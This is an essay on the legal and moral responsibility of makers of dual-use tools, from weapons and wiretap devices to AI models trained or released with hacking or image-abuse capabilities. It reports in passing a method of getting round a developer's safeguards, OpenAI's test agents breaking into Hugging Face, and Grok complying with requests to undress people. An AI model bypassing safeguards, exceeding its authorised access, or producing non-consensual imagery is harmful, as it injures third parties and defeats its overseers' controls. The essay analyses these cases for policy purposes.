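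One objection is that defence is a legitimate purpose, so if a soldier may shoot an invader, someone may design the rifle. Forge accepts that an imminent attack can justify the work, but he points out that the designer produces a blueprint that can still be used after the war. Enthusiasts still build the onager, a catapult used at the siege of Syracuse in 212 BC. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would get one first. By the time the American bombs were ready, that danger had gone, and the United States dropped two of them on Japanese cities. The government ignored a proposal from Szilard and some colleagues to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island instead.

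Forge also argues that designers cannot escape responsibility by working only on defensive weapons, because no such weapons exist. A missile shield can protect a country from a first strike, but it can also protect an aggressor from retaliation after it strikes first. A precise bomb lets a pilot destroy a bridge and spare the hospital beside it, or destroy the hospital and spare the bridge. Forge gives the same answer to designers who say that their weapons only deter. NATO kept cruise missiles to deter the Warsaw Pact, but after the Cold War ended, the United States rearmed its stockpile and used it in the Gulf Wars.

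Forge allows exceptions. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), he requires strong assurance that people will use the results only as a just means in a just cause. In the Kalashnikov essay, he would let scientists work on weapons when their country faces an immediate threat, provided they keep the patents and the makers destroy any leftover weapons. He admits that this may be utopian.

A country that waits for an immediate threat before it designs weapons may well lose the war. Szilard began his efforts in 1935, and the project that built the bomb still needed several years and enormous resources after it started in 1942. The argument that blueprints outlast their makers' intentions also covers too much, because the same is true of designs for lathes and radios, and of published AI weights. A rifle differs from these because harm is its ordinary function. A person who designs something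 for harm can't dismiss the harm as a side effect, so she owes a justification that a car maker does not, though she may have one.

Unlike Forge, legislators mostly ask whether a thing is for *unlawful* use. A hunting rifle is made to kill but has many lawful uses. A pay-television descrambler may have hardly any, though it injures nobody.

### Especially, primarily, likely

Several laws punish makers or hold them liable for what the thing they made is, and the effect of each law depends heavily on a word or two.

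The patent rule that the Supreme Court borrowed for video recorders is now in section 271(c) of the American patent statute (*Infringement of patent*, govinfo). It applies to a seller who knows that a component is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringing a patent, and it exempts ordinary articles of commerce with a substantial lawful use. A court therefore looks at the component's features and its other possible uses. The seller must also know that the combination the component is made for is both patented and infringing.

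Section 1201 of the American copyright statute bans trade in devices that get round digital locks on copyrighted works. A device is illegal if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Somebody designed or produced it primarily to get round the lock.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that.
- The seller, or a partner acting with the seller's knowledge, markets it for that purpose.

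An early case under section 1201 shows that a court can decide what a program was "designed" to do by looking at its function, whatever the programmers' motives. In *Universal v Reimerdes* (2000), film studios sued a hacker magazine for distributing a program that unscrambled DVDs. The defendants said that the programmers had wanted to watch films on computers running Linux, for which no approved player existed. The judge ruled that this motive was immaterial because the programmers had designed the program to unscramble DVDs.

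In 1968 Congress made it a crime, under 18 USC 2512, to make or sell a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The Senate committee behind the bill had in mind microphones hidden in martini olives and cigarette packets, and did not want to ban devices merely for being small or adaptable to eavesdropping. The ban also covers software. In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising StealthGenie, an app that secretly monitored other people's phones, and paid a $500,000 fine.

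Under this wording, a manufacturer can be guilty without wanting anybody to eavesdrop, if the design makes the device's main use plain enough. But the word "primarily" still allows manufacturers to sell an ordinary voice recorder, even if some buyers hide it under a bed.

The British Parliament put more weight on the supplier's state of mind. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make or supply an article, including a program, intending someone to use it for a computer crime such as hacking, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" for such a crime. The second offence is potentially very wide, because even a seller who opposes hacking commits it if she sells a program to a customer she believes will probably hack with it.

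It also matters what counts as the article. Suppose a company sells 1,000 copies of a security program, and each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being used in a crime. No particular copy is likely to be used that way, but the chance that at least one will be is above 99.99 percent. Lord Reid's lottery raises the same problem, and Parliament did not specify whether to assess each copy separately or all of them together. The Crown Prosecution Service advises prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether the program was built mainly for crime and how widely people use it for legitimate purposes. That advice protects most honest sellers in practice, though a seller might reasonably want the protection in the Act itself.

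The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, has a narrower rule. Article 6 covers devices and programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer offences, and only when the supplier intends such an offence. Its drafters had considered covering only things designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove exclusive design. They also rejected covering every device and relying on the supplier's intent alone. They compromised on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools, and added a paragraph protecting people who make or supply such tools for authorised testing.

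### The German security testers

Germany implemented the treaty in 2007 by adding section 202c to its criminal code. The section covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer offences. It alarmed security specialists, because their work consists largely of attacking their clients' systems with the kind of software that criminals use. Those who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court included the head of a security-testing firm and a university teacher who gave such tools to students.

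In May 2009 the court declined to take up their complaints, but its reasons gave the security specialists most of what they wanted. The judges held that a program falls under the section only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing these offences and that intention is outwardly visible. The intention might show in the program itself or in advertising plainly aimed at illegal use. A program does not fall under the section just because it is suited to crime, or even especially suited to it. The complainants therefore faced no real risk of prosecution for their ordinary work.

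The German test is harder for a prosecutor to meet than the American wiretap test, which a device meets if it is primarily useful for spying. The table sorts all six by the evidence that matters most.

| Law | Decisive words or idea | What a court mainly looks at |
|---|---|---|
| US patents, section 271(c) | "especially made or especially adapted" | Features and possible lawful uses |
| US copyright, section 1201 | designed for, little other use, or marketed for | Function, commercial uses or marketing |
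| US wiretap device ban, section 2512 | "primarily useful" | Features |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | intended, or believed likely, to be used for crime | The supplier's aim or expectations |
| Budapest Convention, article 6 | "designed or adapted primarily" | Features, together with the supplier's aim |
| German criminal code, section 202c | a program whose purpose is crime | The maker's aim, if the design or marketing reveals it |

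Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that imitates a skilled intruder, shows how far these approaches can diverge. Companies hire testers to check with it whether their defences would detect an attack. Criminals also use it, mostly in pirated copies. Microsoft said in 2023 that ransomware linked to such copies had been used in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

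A judge who looked only at features would have trouble with Cobalt Strike, because its ability to avoid detection helps both thieves and security testers, who would learn little from an attack that set off every alarm. A judge who looked at actual uses would have to decide whether to count pirated copies, which the maker never sold. The maker's aim and marketing favour the tool much more clearly, since its owner, Fortra, sells it to security professionals and went to court alongside Microsoft in 2023 to shut down servers running pirated copies.

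Features are still useful evidence of a maker's aim. If a program deletes a hospital's backups, encrypts its records and displays a demand for payment, those features strongly suggest that it was made for extortion. Aim is closer to what makes a maker blameworthy, but features are harder to disguise. They are the best evidence when an honest customer would have no reason to want them, which is why the hidden microphone is an easy case and Cobalt Strike is a difficult one.

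### A bad part in a good product

A maker accused of selling a harmful feature will often point to everything else the product does. Whether that helps depends on whether the court examines the whole product or only the feature.

Quanta sold disc drives for computers. Ricoh held patents on methods of writing to discs and argued that the drives contained separate parts whose only function was to carry out those methods. A lower court dismissed the claim because people could also use the drives to read discs, which did not infringe the patents. In *Ricoh Company v. Quanta Computer* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, overturned that part of the ruling, with one judge dissenting.

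The majority reasoned that Quanta would be liable if it knowingly sold a bare chip useful only for infringement, and that it should not escape liability "merely by embedding that microcontroller in a larger product". Otherwise a seller could avoid liability by adding a harmless feature, and a company that both made such a chip and built it into something else would never be liable. The judges repeated an example from Ricoh, in which someone patents a method of taking messages on an answering machine. On the dissenting judge's approach, the maker of an infringing machine would be liable for the plain version but not for the same machine with a telephone built in.

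*Sony* did not stand in the way. A Betamax owner used the same tuner and recording mechanism to tape a programme lawfully as to infringe copyright, so there was no separate bad part for a court to examine. (The appeals court did not find Quanta liable. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the drives really contained such parts.)

A seller can also try the opposite tactic and point to a harmless ingredient. In *Hodosh v Block Drug* (1987), a company accused of selling an infringing toothpaste for sensitive teeth argued that the active ingredient, potassium nitrate, was a common chemical with many uses. The court examined the toothpaste rather than the ingredient, because the company sold the toothpaste.

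The Federal Circuit's *Fujitsu Limited v. Netgear Inc* (2010) concerned wireless equipment that could split messages into fragments, using a method that Philips had patented. Netgear argued that the feature was off by default and that more than 40 percent of its settings left messages whole. The court compared the feature to an editing tool in Microsoft Word that it had judged in an earlier case without considering Word's many other uses. It required a "separate and distinct" feature to have a lawful use of its own, and did not count switching the feature off as a use.

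Netgear still won on most of its products. Philips had to prove that customers had turned the feature on, and it had evidence for only four models. That evidence came from records of support staff advising customers to turn it on. The user manuals showed only that customers could do so. In patent law, then, the maker of such a feature is not liable if nobody uses it. The wiretap ban is stricter, since the maker of a wiretapping device can be guilty before anyone has used it to listen to a call.

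The copyright statute's ban on tools for defeating copy protection covers any product "or part thereof", so a single component can violate it. In *321 Studios v MGM* (2004), a company said customers used its DVD-copying software to back up films they had bought. A federal judge in California still ruled against the company, noting that one part of the software existed solely to defeat the DVDs' encryption.

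These cases concern patents and copyright, where the harm is usually financial, but their reasoning carries over quite well to more serious harm. A security program might have two modules, one that scans a hospital's network for flaws and one that locks the hospital's files and demands a ransom. The scanner's legitimate uses shouldn't excuse the ransom module, and if the maker could have sold the scanner alone, the ransom module shouldn't make the scanner suspect.

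It is hard to know where to stop dividing a tool into parts, because almost any weapon can be divided into innocent ones. The ransom module itself consists of routines that list files, encrypt them and display a message, and hospitals need all of those routines. *Ricoh* and *Fujitsu* suggest stopping at the smallest part that does a distinct job for the user. That part is fairly easy to identify when engineers have built it as a separate module, but much harder when the same mechanism does both good and bad jobs, as in the Betamax.

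### Equipment for finding believers

In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party outlawed organisations of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, and began a violent campaign against its members. According to a lawsuit that some victims filed in California in 2011, the party wanted a national system for tracking believers online, which Chinese engineers could not yet build. The American network company Cisco won contracts to develop it.

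The plaintiffs accused Cisco of more than selling routers to a bad government. They alleged that its engineers, working partly from San Jose, built a system to identify Falun Gong members by analysing patterns in their internet use. They also alleged that Cisco's brochures promoted its products as useful for the Chinese Communist Party's campaign against Falun Gong, using the party's own name for the campaign. In *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, Sherman (2026) reports that the Associated Press reviewed a 2008 presentation in which Cisco claimed its products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. Cisco has denied customising its products for repression, and no court tried the facts.

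The Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), decided on 23 June, ended the case on grounds unrelated to the design of network equipment, so no trial will take place under the laws the plaintiffs relied on. By six votes to three, the justices held that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. They reasoned that creating such claims is a job for Congress, partly because the lawsuits touch on foreign policy. Since the plaintiffs had no claim for persecution under the statute, they also had none for helping with it.

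One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 Act that allows suits against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. Eight justices agreed that the Act does not cover people who only help a torturer. Justice Sotomayor dissented on that point, arguing that a company that sets up a torture chamber with all the necessary tools does subject the victims to torture. On the majority's interpretation, a company that only equipped the room would apparently not be liable under the Act.

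Former war-crimes ambassador David Scheffer objects that the decision prevents any effective examination of the allegations under federal law, in a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*. Scheffer had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, but his point seems right. The Court did not clear Cisco of wrongdoing, and its decision is not legal authority for the toolmaker principle.

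The Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), which the Supreme Court reversed, is the only appeals ruling on what such a design means for its maker. It no longer binds anyone, but its reasoning is still worth considering. Cisco argued that the police could have used its tools lawfully. The judges accepted that the police did use them for some legitimate work, but held that this did not make Cisco's help with persecution any less substantial. They drew on the trial of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, in which an international tribunal reasoned that "perfectly innocuous items, such as satellite phones" can assist crimes. The test was the actual effect of the help.

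One precedent is a 1946 case in which a British military court convicted two businessmen of selling Zyklon B, a pesticide used to kill lice, to the SS, knowing that the SS was killing people with it. In another post-war trial, judges acquitted sellers of poison gas because the evidence did not show that the sellers knew of its criminal use. Both verdicts depended on what the sellers knew, not on what the chemical was made for. A seller can therefore be convicted for supplying a product with a legitimate use if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to commit a crime.

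The Ninth Circuit adopted knowledge as its test for the same reason. Two other federal appeals courts had relied on the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court to require that the helper act with the purpose of furthering the crime. Cisco also argued that its help must have been "specifically directed" at the crimes, but the judges answered that the international tribunal behind that requirement had later abandoned it. Under the knowledge test, the claim did not strictly depend on Cisco's alleged customisation, though customisation would make both the knowledge and the help much easier to prove.

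The customisation would matter even more under a test of purpose. If Cisco had sold China the same routers it sold to every telephone company, a court could infer little from the design, just as Justice Kagan would infer little from a pistol with a Spanish name. Far fewer ordinary customers would want a feature that picks out members of one persecuted religion. Cisco could correctly reply that finding Falun Gong members was lawful police work under Chinese law. But the claim against Cisco rested on international law, under which China's ban on the movement could not make torturing its members a lawful use.

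## Whether training a model for a harmful capability changes the analysis

If Cisco's engineers did build a feature for identifying Falun Gong members, a court could have read the specifications and asked who would want it. AI developers seldom specify a skill this way. They choose what a model learns from and which answers to reward, and the model may become able to break into hospital networks whether or not anyone wanted that. To determine what a model is for, a court therefore has to ask what its developer trained it to do, and why.

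A developer can end up with a dangerous model in at least five ways:

- The capability comes with general training, and nobody aimed at it.
- The developer discovers the capability and releases the model anyway.
- The developer trains the capability on purpose for legitimate users, and restricts who gets it.
- The developer trains the capability only to measure how dangerous the model could become.
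- The developer makes the model for a wrong.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

People who accuse a company of training a model to do harm often don't say whether the training changed the model's capability or its disposition. Two episodes from 2022 show how much one can change without the other.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses a model that proposes molecules as possible drugs and normally penalizes those it predicts to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the company's researchers reversed that penalty. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, reports that in under six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. Nobody made the molecules, and many of them may be harmless or impossible to produce.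 But most of the dangerous capability came from the same toxicity predictions that the company used to keep its drugs safe.

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, further trained an openly published language model on more than three years of posts from a notoriously racist board on the website 4chan. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to post tens of thousands of messages on the board. He also published the model on Hugging Face, which later blocked downloads. The original model could already write racist abuse when prompted, so Kilcher's training added little capability. It mainly made the model write such abuse by default.

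A model's bad disposition is usually better evidence of its maker's purpose than a dangerous capability is, because few honest users want a model that insults people unprompted. Kilcher regarded GPT-4chan as a prank and pointed out that it beat the original model on a test of truthfulness, but hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning it. A lack of refusals is harder to interpret, because a thief and a security tester hired by a hospital would both like a model that never refuses a request to attack the hospital's network.

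### A capability that nobody aimed at

Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. The company said it had not specifically trained the model to find software flaws. It said the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work, and that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

This account is plausible because an engineer has to find what is wrong with a program before repairing it. It is also the account that suits Anthropic best, and nobody can confirm it by inspecting the model's weights. The evidence would be in the company's training records, which show what the model practised and what it was rewarded for. In a lawsuit, those records would matter as much as StreamCast's internal documents did in *Grokster*.

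The company worried more about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into working pieces of an attack and then join the pieces into a complete one. The British government's AI Security Institute confirmed that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. It was the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

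If Anthropic's account is right, the company did not intend to help thieves, and it may not have known what the model could do until it tested it. But anyone who trains a stronger general model after April 2026 can foresee that it will find flaws, even if its training includes no security exercises. The AI Security Institute has tracked these abilities since 2023, and two years before its Mythos tests the best models could barely finish beginners' exercises. A developer may still truthfully say, "We didn't train it to do that," which answers an accusation of intent but no longer answers a claim of negligence.

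### Finding out and releasing anyway

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Cheng and colleagues name the model's skill at attacks as a main reason for the restriction. But Anthropic intended to release similar models to the public later, according to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026). By June customers were using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

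The American government then used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for everyone. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues report in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) that Anthropic believed the order was a response to a method of bypassing its safeguards, essentially by asking a model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

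A leading developer in 2026 normally knows that its model is dangerous and sells it with safeguards. Knowing this does not make the sale wrong, since companies reasonably sell chainsaws that they know are dangerous. But the developer has chosen to expose other people to a risk it understands, and it has to be able to explain why.

Anthropic's answer to the government was partly about causation. It said that the flaws in question were simple and that other public models could find them without any trick. It has also proposed a scale that scores ways around safeguards from 0 to 4, with a finding scoring 0 if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time. This reasoning is close to the but-for test in negligence. It is fair when applied to any one model but works less well as a general defence. If five developers each release a similar model, each can truthfully point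 to the other four, and on that reasoning none ever has to answer for misuse.

The risk to hospitals depends more on whether a developer releases a model than on whether it trained the model to attack them. A model trained for such attacks harms nobody if the developer keeps it secure, but one that acquired the skill by accident may harm many people once it is sold. Releasing a model that the developer knows can attack hospitals is therefore at least as serious a decision as training it to do so.

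A company can also create a dangerous capability without training a model, by adding software to somebody else's model that gives it tools, instructions and a way to check its results. A rule that applied only to those who train models would not cover that company. Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess such a system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. They point out that European law has no clear name for this role.

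### Training a model for defenders

OpenAI has deliberately adapted a model for security work. In February 2026 it began Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies people who want to use its models for sensitive security tasks. In April it offered vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version it had trained to refuse fewer defensive requests and to help analyse programs whose source code is unavailable. Much of this training changed when the model refuses, because the ordinary version could already do some of the work but refused to.

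Restricting access is good evidence of a legitimate purpose, since it costs the developer sales. But the restriction can be a sham, and a court can learn very little from it if vetting applicants is only a formality. The court would learn more from how many applicants the developer turned away and what it did when an approved customer broke the rules.

The same programme also prevents the developer from pleading ignorance. Suppose the developer approves the thief after glancing at a forged letter from a hospital. The second hospital doesn't need to prove that the developer could foresee a break-in, because the developer wrote its access rules to prevent one. The remaining issue is whether the developer applied those rules with reasonable care. The standard ought to be high, because a model trained for attacks and freed from most of its refusals is more dangerous in a thief's hands than the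 ordinary version. The danger is also greater if the weights leak, so the developer has to secure them as well as screen its customers.

### Training a dangerous model to measure it

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them, because it could not take the weights back once they were out. Its researchers trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace and colleagues, 2025) reports that even these versions did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, they were at most slightly more capable than other open models. These results helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights.

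OpenAI deliberately trained the model for harmful capabilities, but it is hard to see what was blameworthy about it. The researchers wanted to find out how dangerous the model could become, and they did not publish the dangerous versions. If a rule had condemned the training itself, OpenAI would have had to either publish the model without knowing this or not publish it at all. The drug researchers who reversed the toxicity penalty have much the same defence.

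The defence has limits. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a reassuring result and set the danger level itself, so outsiders have some reason to want their own test. A good purpose also does not excuse careless work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, the company's reasons for the test did not lessen the harm to Hugging Face. Unless somebody deletes them, the dangerous versions also remain after the experiment, as Forge's blueprints remain after the war.

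### Apps that undress people

A "nudification" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Customers who use it this way are doing what its maker intended, so the maker can hardly call it misuse.

The European Union has banned such apps since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to the list of forbidden practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) concerns systems that generate or manipulate realistic pictures, recordings or "similar material of an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or show such a person in sexual activity, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system on the market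 or into service in either of two situations:

- Producing the forbidden material is "the intended purpose of the AI system".
- The system's design, training or capabilities, among other things, make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", with no need for "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards".

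The ban does not cover an image of an adult whose consent fully meets that definition. Nor does it cover an edit, such as a new background, that neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. For child abuse material, consent is irrelevant, and the exception is a "without right" defence under national law. According to the preamble, this defence protects police work and compliance testing. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making banned material, so generating an image by accident does not break it. Companies risk a fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

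The Crime and Policing legislation that the British government introduced in February 2025 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a child sexual abuse image-generator. The term covers anything, including a program or electronic information, "made or adapted" for creating such images or helping to create them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and there are defences for work such as investigating crime. In November 2025 the government announced an addition that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce these images.

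The testers needed permission because the British offence covers making and possessing the model, even if the maker never shares it, so training alone can be a crime. The EU ban applies to a maker only when it puts a system on the market or into service, and according to the preamble, the ban should not stop companies from developing the general ability to make images. The British rule seems right for a model whose only legitimate users are police officers and testers, but it would be a poor rule for one that finds software flaws.

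### Grok and the general image generator

Around the new year of 2026, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, placed responsibility on the users, replying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI first restricted the feature to paying customers, then said in mid-January that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

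Grok is a general chatbot, and people use its image tools for many harmless things. Its developer could see the images appearing in public under its product's name. Of the five cases, this fits the one where a company discovers a capability and keeps supplying it.

Outrage over Grok led to the EU ban, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), and the ban's section on inadequate safeguards reads as if the drafters had Grok in mind. The images were foreseeable and easy to reproduce, and no user had to modify anything. The ban came too late to apply to those images, but a service that behaved the same way today would very probably break it, whatever its maker intended. The preamble lists safeguards a company might use, including cleaning the training data, refusal training and filters on what users type. They count as adequate if they match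 the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

The British offence almost certainly does not cover Grok. xAI did not make or adapt it to produce images of child abuse, and a missing safeguard does not turn a general program into one made for that purpose. In January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the same legislation would also make it a crime to supply tools designed to make intimate images without consent, an offence that would also depend on the tool's purpose.

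The British law, however, covers published weights more clearly than the EU ban does. Its definition includes electronic information, so it covers a small file that adapts an open model for making abuse images, even on its own. The EU ban applies to AI "systems". The Swedish commentator Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not protect a forbidden system, so someone who adapts an open model and offers a finished app for undressing people may well break the ban. He thinks it much less obvious that publishing the weights alone would. And if a user has to retrain an open model before it produces such images, the publisher can argue that this is a "significant technical modification". The Commission's planned guidelines may settle the point. It is consulting on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's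 *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Two German prosecutors consider the provider

Even without a special ban, a provider might be guilty of helping a user commit a crime. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility under German law. Two computer scientists wrote scenarios in which a user makes realistic child abuse images with a model. The scenarios varied in factors such as the model's purpose, its safeguards and whether users download it. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars judged the scenarios in separate groups, then discussed them until they agreed.

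They concluded that the user is the main offender, and that the person legally responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. German criminal law punishes only human beings, so this person would be a chief executive or an independent developer, not the company. The offence requires intent, so carelessness is not enough. But in German law, intent can include foreseeing a crime as possible and accepting that it may happen. That is much less demanding than Justice Kagan's requirement that the merchant make the crime "his own".

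On this approach, what the maker trained the model for and what it left out are both evidence of its state of mind:

- If a model's purpose is to make abuse images, the intention to help is clear.
- If its stated purpose includes nudity in general, that may help a prosecutor to prove intent.
- If the safeguards are state of the art, a charge of aiding is unlikely to succeed.
- If there are none, or they are out of date, a court may conclude that the provider accepted the risk.

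The safeguards have to be up to date when the user gets access. For a hosted model that means at every request, and for a downloadable one at the time of download, which could be years after publication. When someone else adapts the model, most of the responsibility moves to whoever changed it last.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues sensibly find that terms of use forbidding abuse images do not protect the provider. They add that such a clause may be used as proof that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. The clause does show foresight, but it is poor evidence of acceptance, since nearly every developer has one, including those that work hardest to prevent the images. A court that treated it as proof of acceptance would punish providers for having a rule they should have.

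These are the opinions of four lawyers, and no court has tested them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal case against a provider. They do recall that in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had accessed child abuse images through the internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

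### The five cases under the five views

The table applies each view to the developer in each case. It assumes that a user does serious harm with the model, except in the case of training to measure, where harm can occur only if the model leaves the developer's control.

| Case | Responsibility lies with the user | Only misuse the maker intends | Foreseeable misuse | Severe misuse, however careful the maker | An AI service is not a tool |
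|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability from general training | User answers | Maker does not answer | Maker answers if reasonable testing and precautions would have prevented the harm | Maker pays | A host answers for plainly harmful requests it should have refused |
| Discovered and released | User answers | Maker does not answer, unless it goes on to promote the misuse | Maker answers if it left out a reasonable safeguard | Maker pays | The same, and the host has less excuse |
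| Trained for legitimate users | User answers | Maker does not answer if the restriction is sincere | Maker answers for careless vetting or security | Maker pays | A host must also act on what it learns about approved users |
| Trained to measure risk | A thief answers if he steals it; if it escapes by itself, the maker was the user | Maker does not answer | Maker answers for careless containment | Maker pays | No customer, so the maker answers for its own conduct |
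| Made for a wrong | User answers, and so does a maker who acts as his partner | Maker answers | Maker answers, since the reasonable precaution was not to offer it | Maker pays if the harm is large enough | The service commits the wrong on request |

Deliberate training makes no difference under strict liability, and very little if responsibility lies with the user, because neither view assigns liability by how the capability arose. It matters most to people who ask what the maker intended, but even they treat the first four cases alike. Their answer changes only when the maker builds a model for a wrongful purpose.

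Strict liability for severe misuse can leave some victims with nothing, as the last row of the fourth column shows, even though it sounds like the harshest view. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, for example, would apply it only to catastrophes, so a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her would get nothing. She would have to rely on one of the other views, or on a ban like the EU's.

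### What deliberate training adds

Deliberate training proves foresight, because a developer that spends a month teaching its model to break into networks cannot later claim that a break-in was unforeseeable. If the model learned to do this from general training, the hospital would have to prove what a reasonable developer would have expected, which could require expert witnesses and take several years.

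Such training is also evidence of the developer's purpose, depending on what the model is trained to do. Training it to enter a test network and report the weaknesses suggests a product for security teams, while training it to delete backups and draft ransom notes suggests one for extortion. Older laws on wiretaps and hacking tools similarly treat a product's features as evidence of its purpose. The rewards used in training are in some ways better evidence than features, because they show which behavior the developer wanted more of.

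Training a model for a harmful capability also makes that capability a choice the developer has to justify. If an ability to find flaws comes with general coding skill, the developer can say that removing it would ruin the product. But if the developer added the ability in a separate stage of training, the version from before that stage still exists, and it may do everything that ordinary customers want. If so, the hospital can cite that version as a reasonable alternative design under product liability law.

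The earlier version also helps show whether the training caused the break-in. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the earlier version could break into a copy of the hospital's network in 2 attempts out of 100, and that after a month of special training the model succeeds in 40. If the thief made only one attempt and got in, there is about a 95 percent chance that the earlier version would have failed, since only 2 of every 40 successes would have happened anyway. But if he made 100 independent attempts, the earlier version would have had about an 87 percent chance of getting him in. The developer would certainly point this out, and its own records of the attack might show how many attempts he made.

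Training a model to break into networks proves that the developer intended it to have that ability, but not that she wanted criminals to use it. The access rules, marketing and customer list are better evidence of that. The fewer honest users a model has, the more strongly training it suggests that the developer intended misuse. Many people have an honest use for a model that finds security flaws, but only police and testers have one for a generator of child abuse images. A developer who trains such a generator and offers it to the public can only intend it to be misused.

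A developer that deliberately trains a dangerous capability should have a reason that would satisfy the people it puts at risk, and take precautions that match the danger. GPT-5.4-Cyber appears to have such a reason, since hospitals need people who can attack their systems with permission. OpenAI's worst-case study clearly had one, GPT-4chan had a weak one, and a nudification app has none.

### The developer that would rather not know

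If deliberate training counts against a developer, a cynical one can train its model on all the code it can find, never mention security, run no tests and let the capability emerge without targeted training. If sued, it can claim that it didn't know about the capability. Meanwhile, the company that trained a model for hospital testers, vetted its customers and documented everything has created a detailed record that its opponents can use as evidence. This problem resembles the incentive not to test, but it is worse in one respect, because the cynical developer still gets the capability and can sell it.

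The excuse that a capability was accidental gets weaker every year, because since Mythos a reasonable developer expects a strong coding model to be good at hacking. The EU ban goes further and does not depend on what the company knew. It lists both training and capabilities as things that can make a forbidden image foreseeable, so a developer has no better defense under the ban if its model acquired the capability unintentionally.

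Courts should also treat deliberate training as proof that the developer understood the danger, not as misconduct in itself. If it were misconduct, cynical and honest developers alike would be right to avoid it. If courts instead ask what the developer did about the danger, the company that vetted its customers has a good answer. The cynical developer doesn't, and its failure to test counts as the carelessness that the hospital alleges.

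This does not completely remove the legal advantage of not knowing what a model can do. A case based on missing tests is still hard to build, and a jury may be more impressed by a memo containing the instruction "train it to break in" than by the absence of any memo. A legal duty to test strong models for a short list of dangerous capabilities, whether or not the developer trained for them, would reduce that advantage more than any refinement of the law of intent. It would also require other developers to produce the kind of evidence that only honest developers produce now.

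## Whether harmful uses can be blocked while legitimate uses remain

A hammer maker could stop every burglary committed with its hammers only by no longer selling them, which would hurt carpenters far more than burglars. Much of the toolmaker principle's appeal comes from cases like this, where the maker can't prevent misuse without taking the tool away from everyone. An AI model can refuse a request, so its developer may be able to block some misuse while keeping the model available for legitimate uses.

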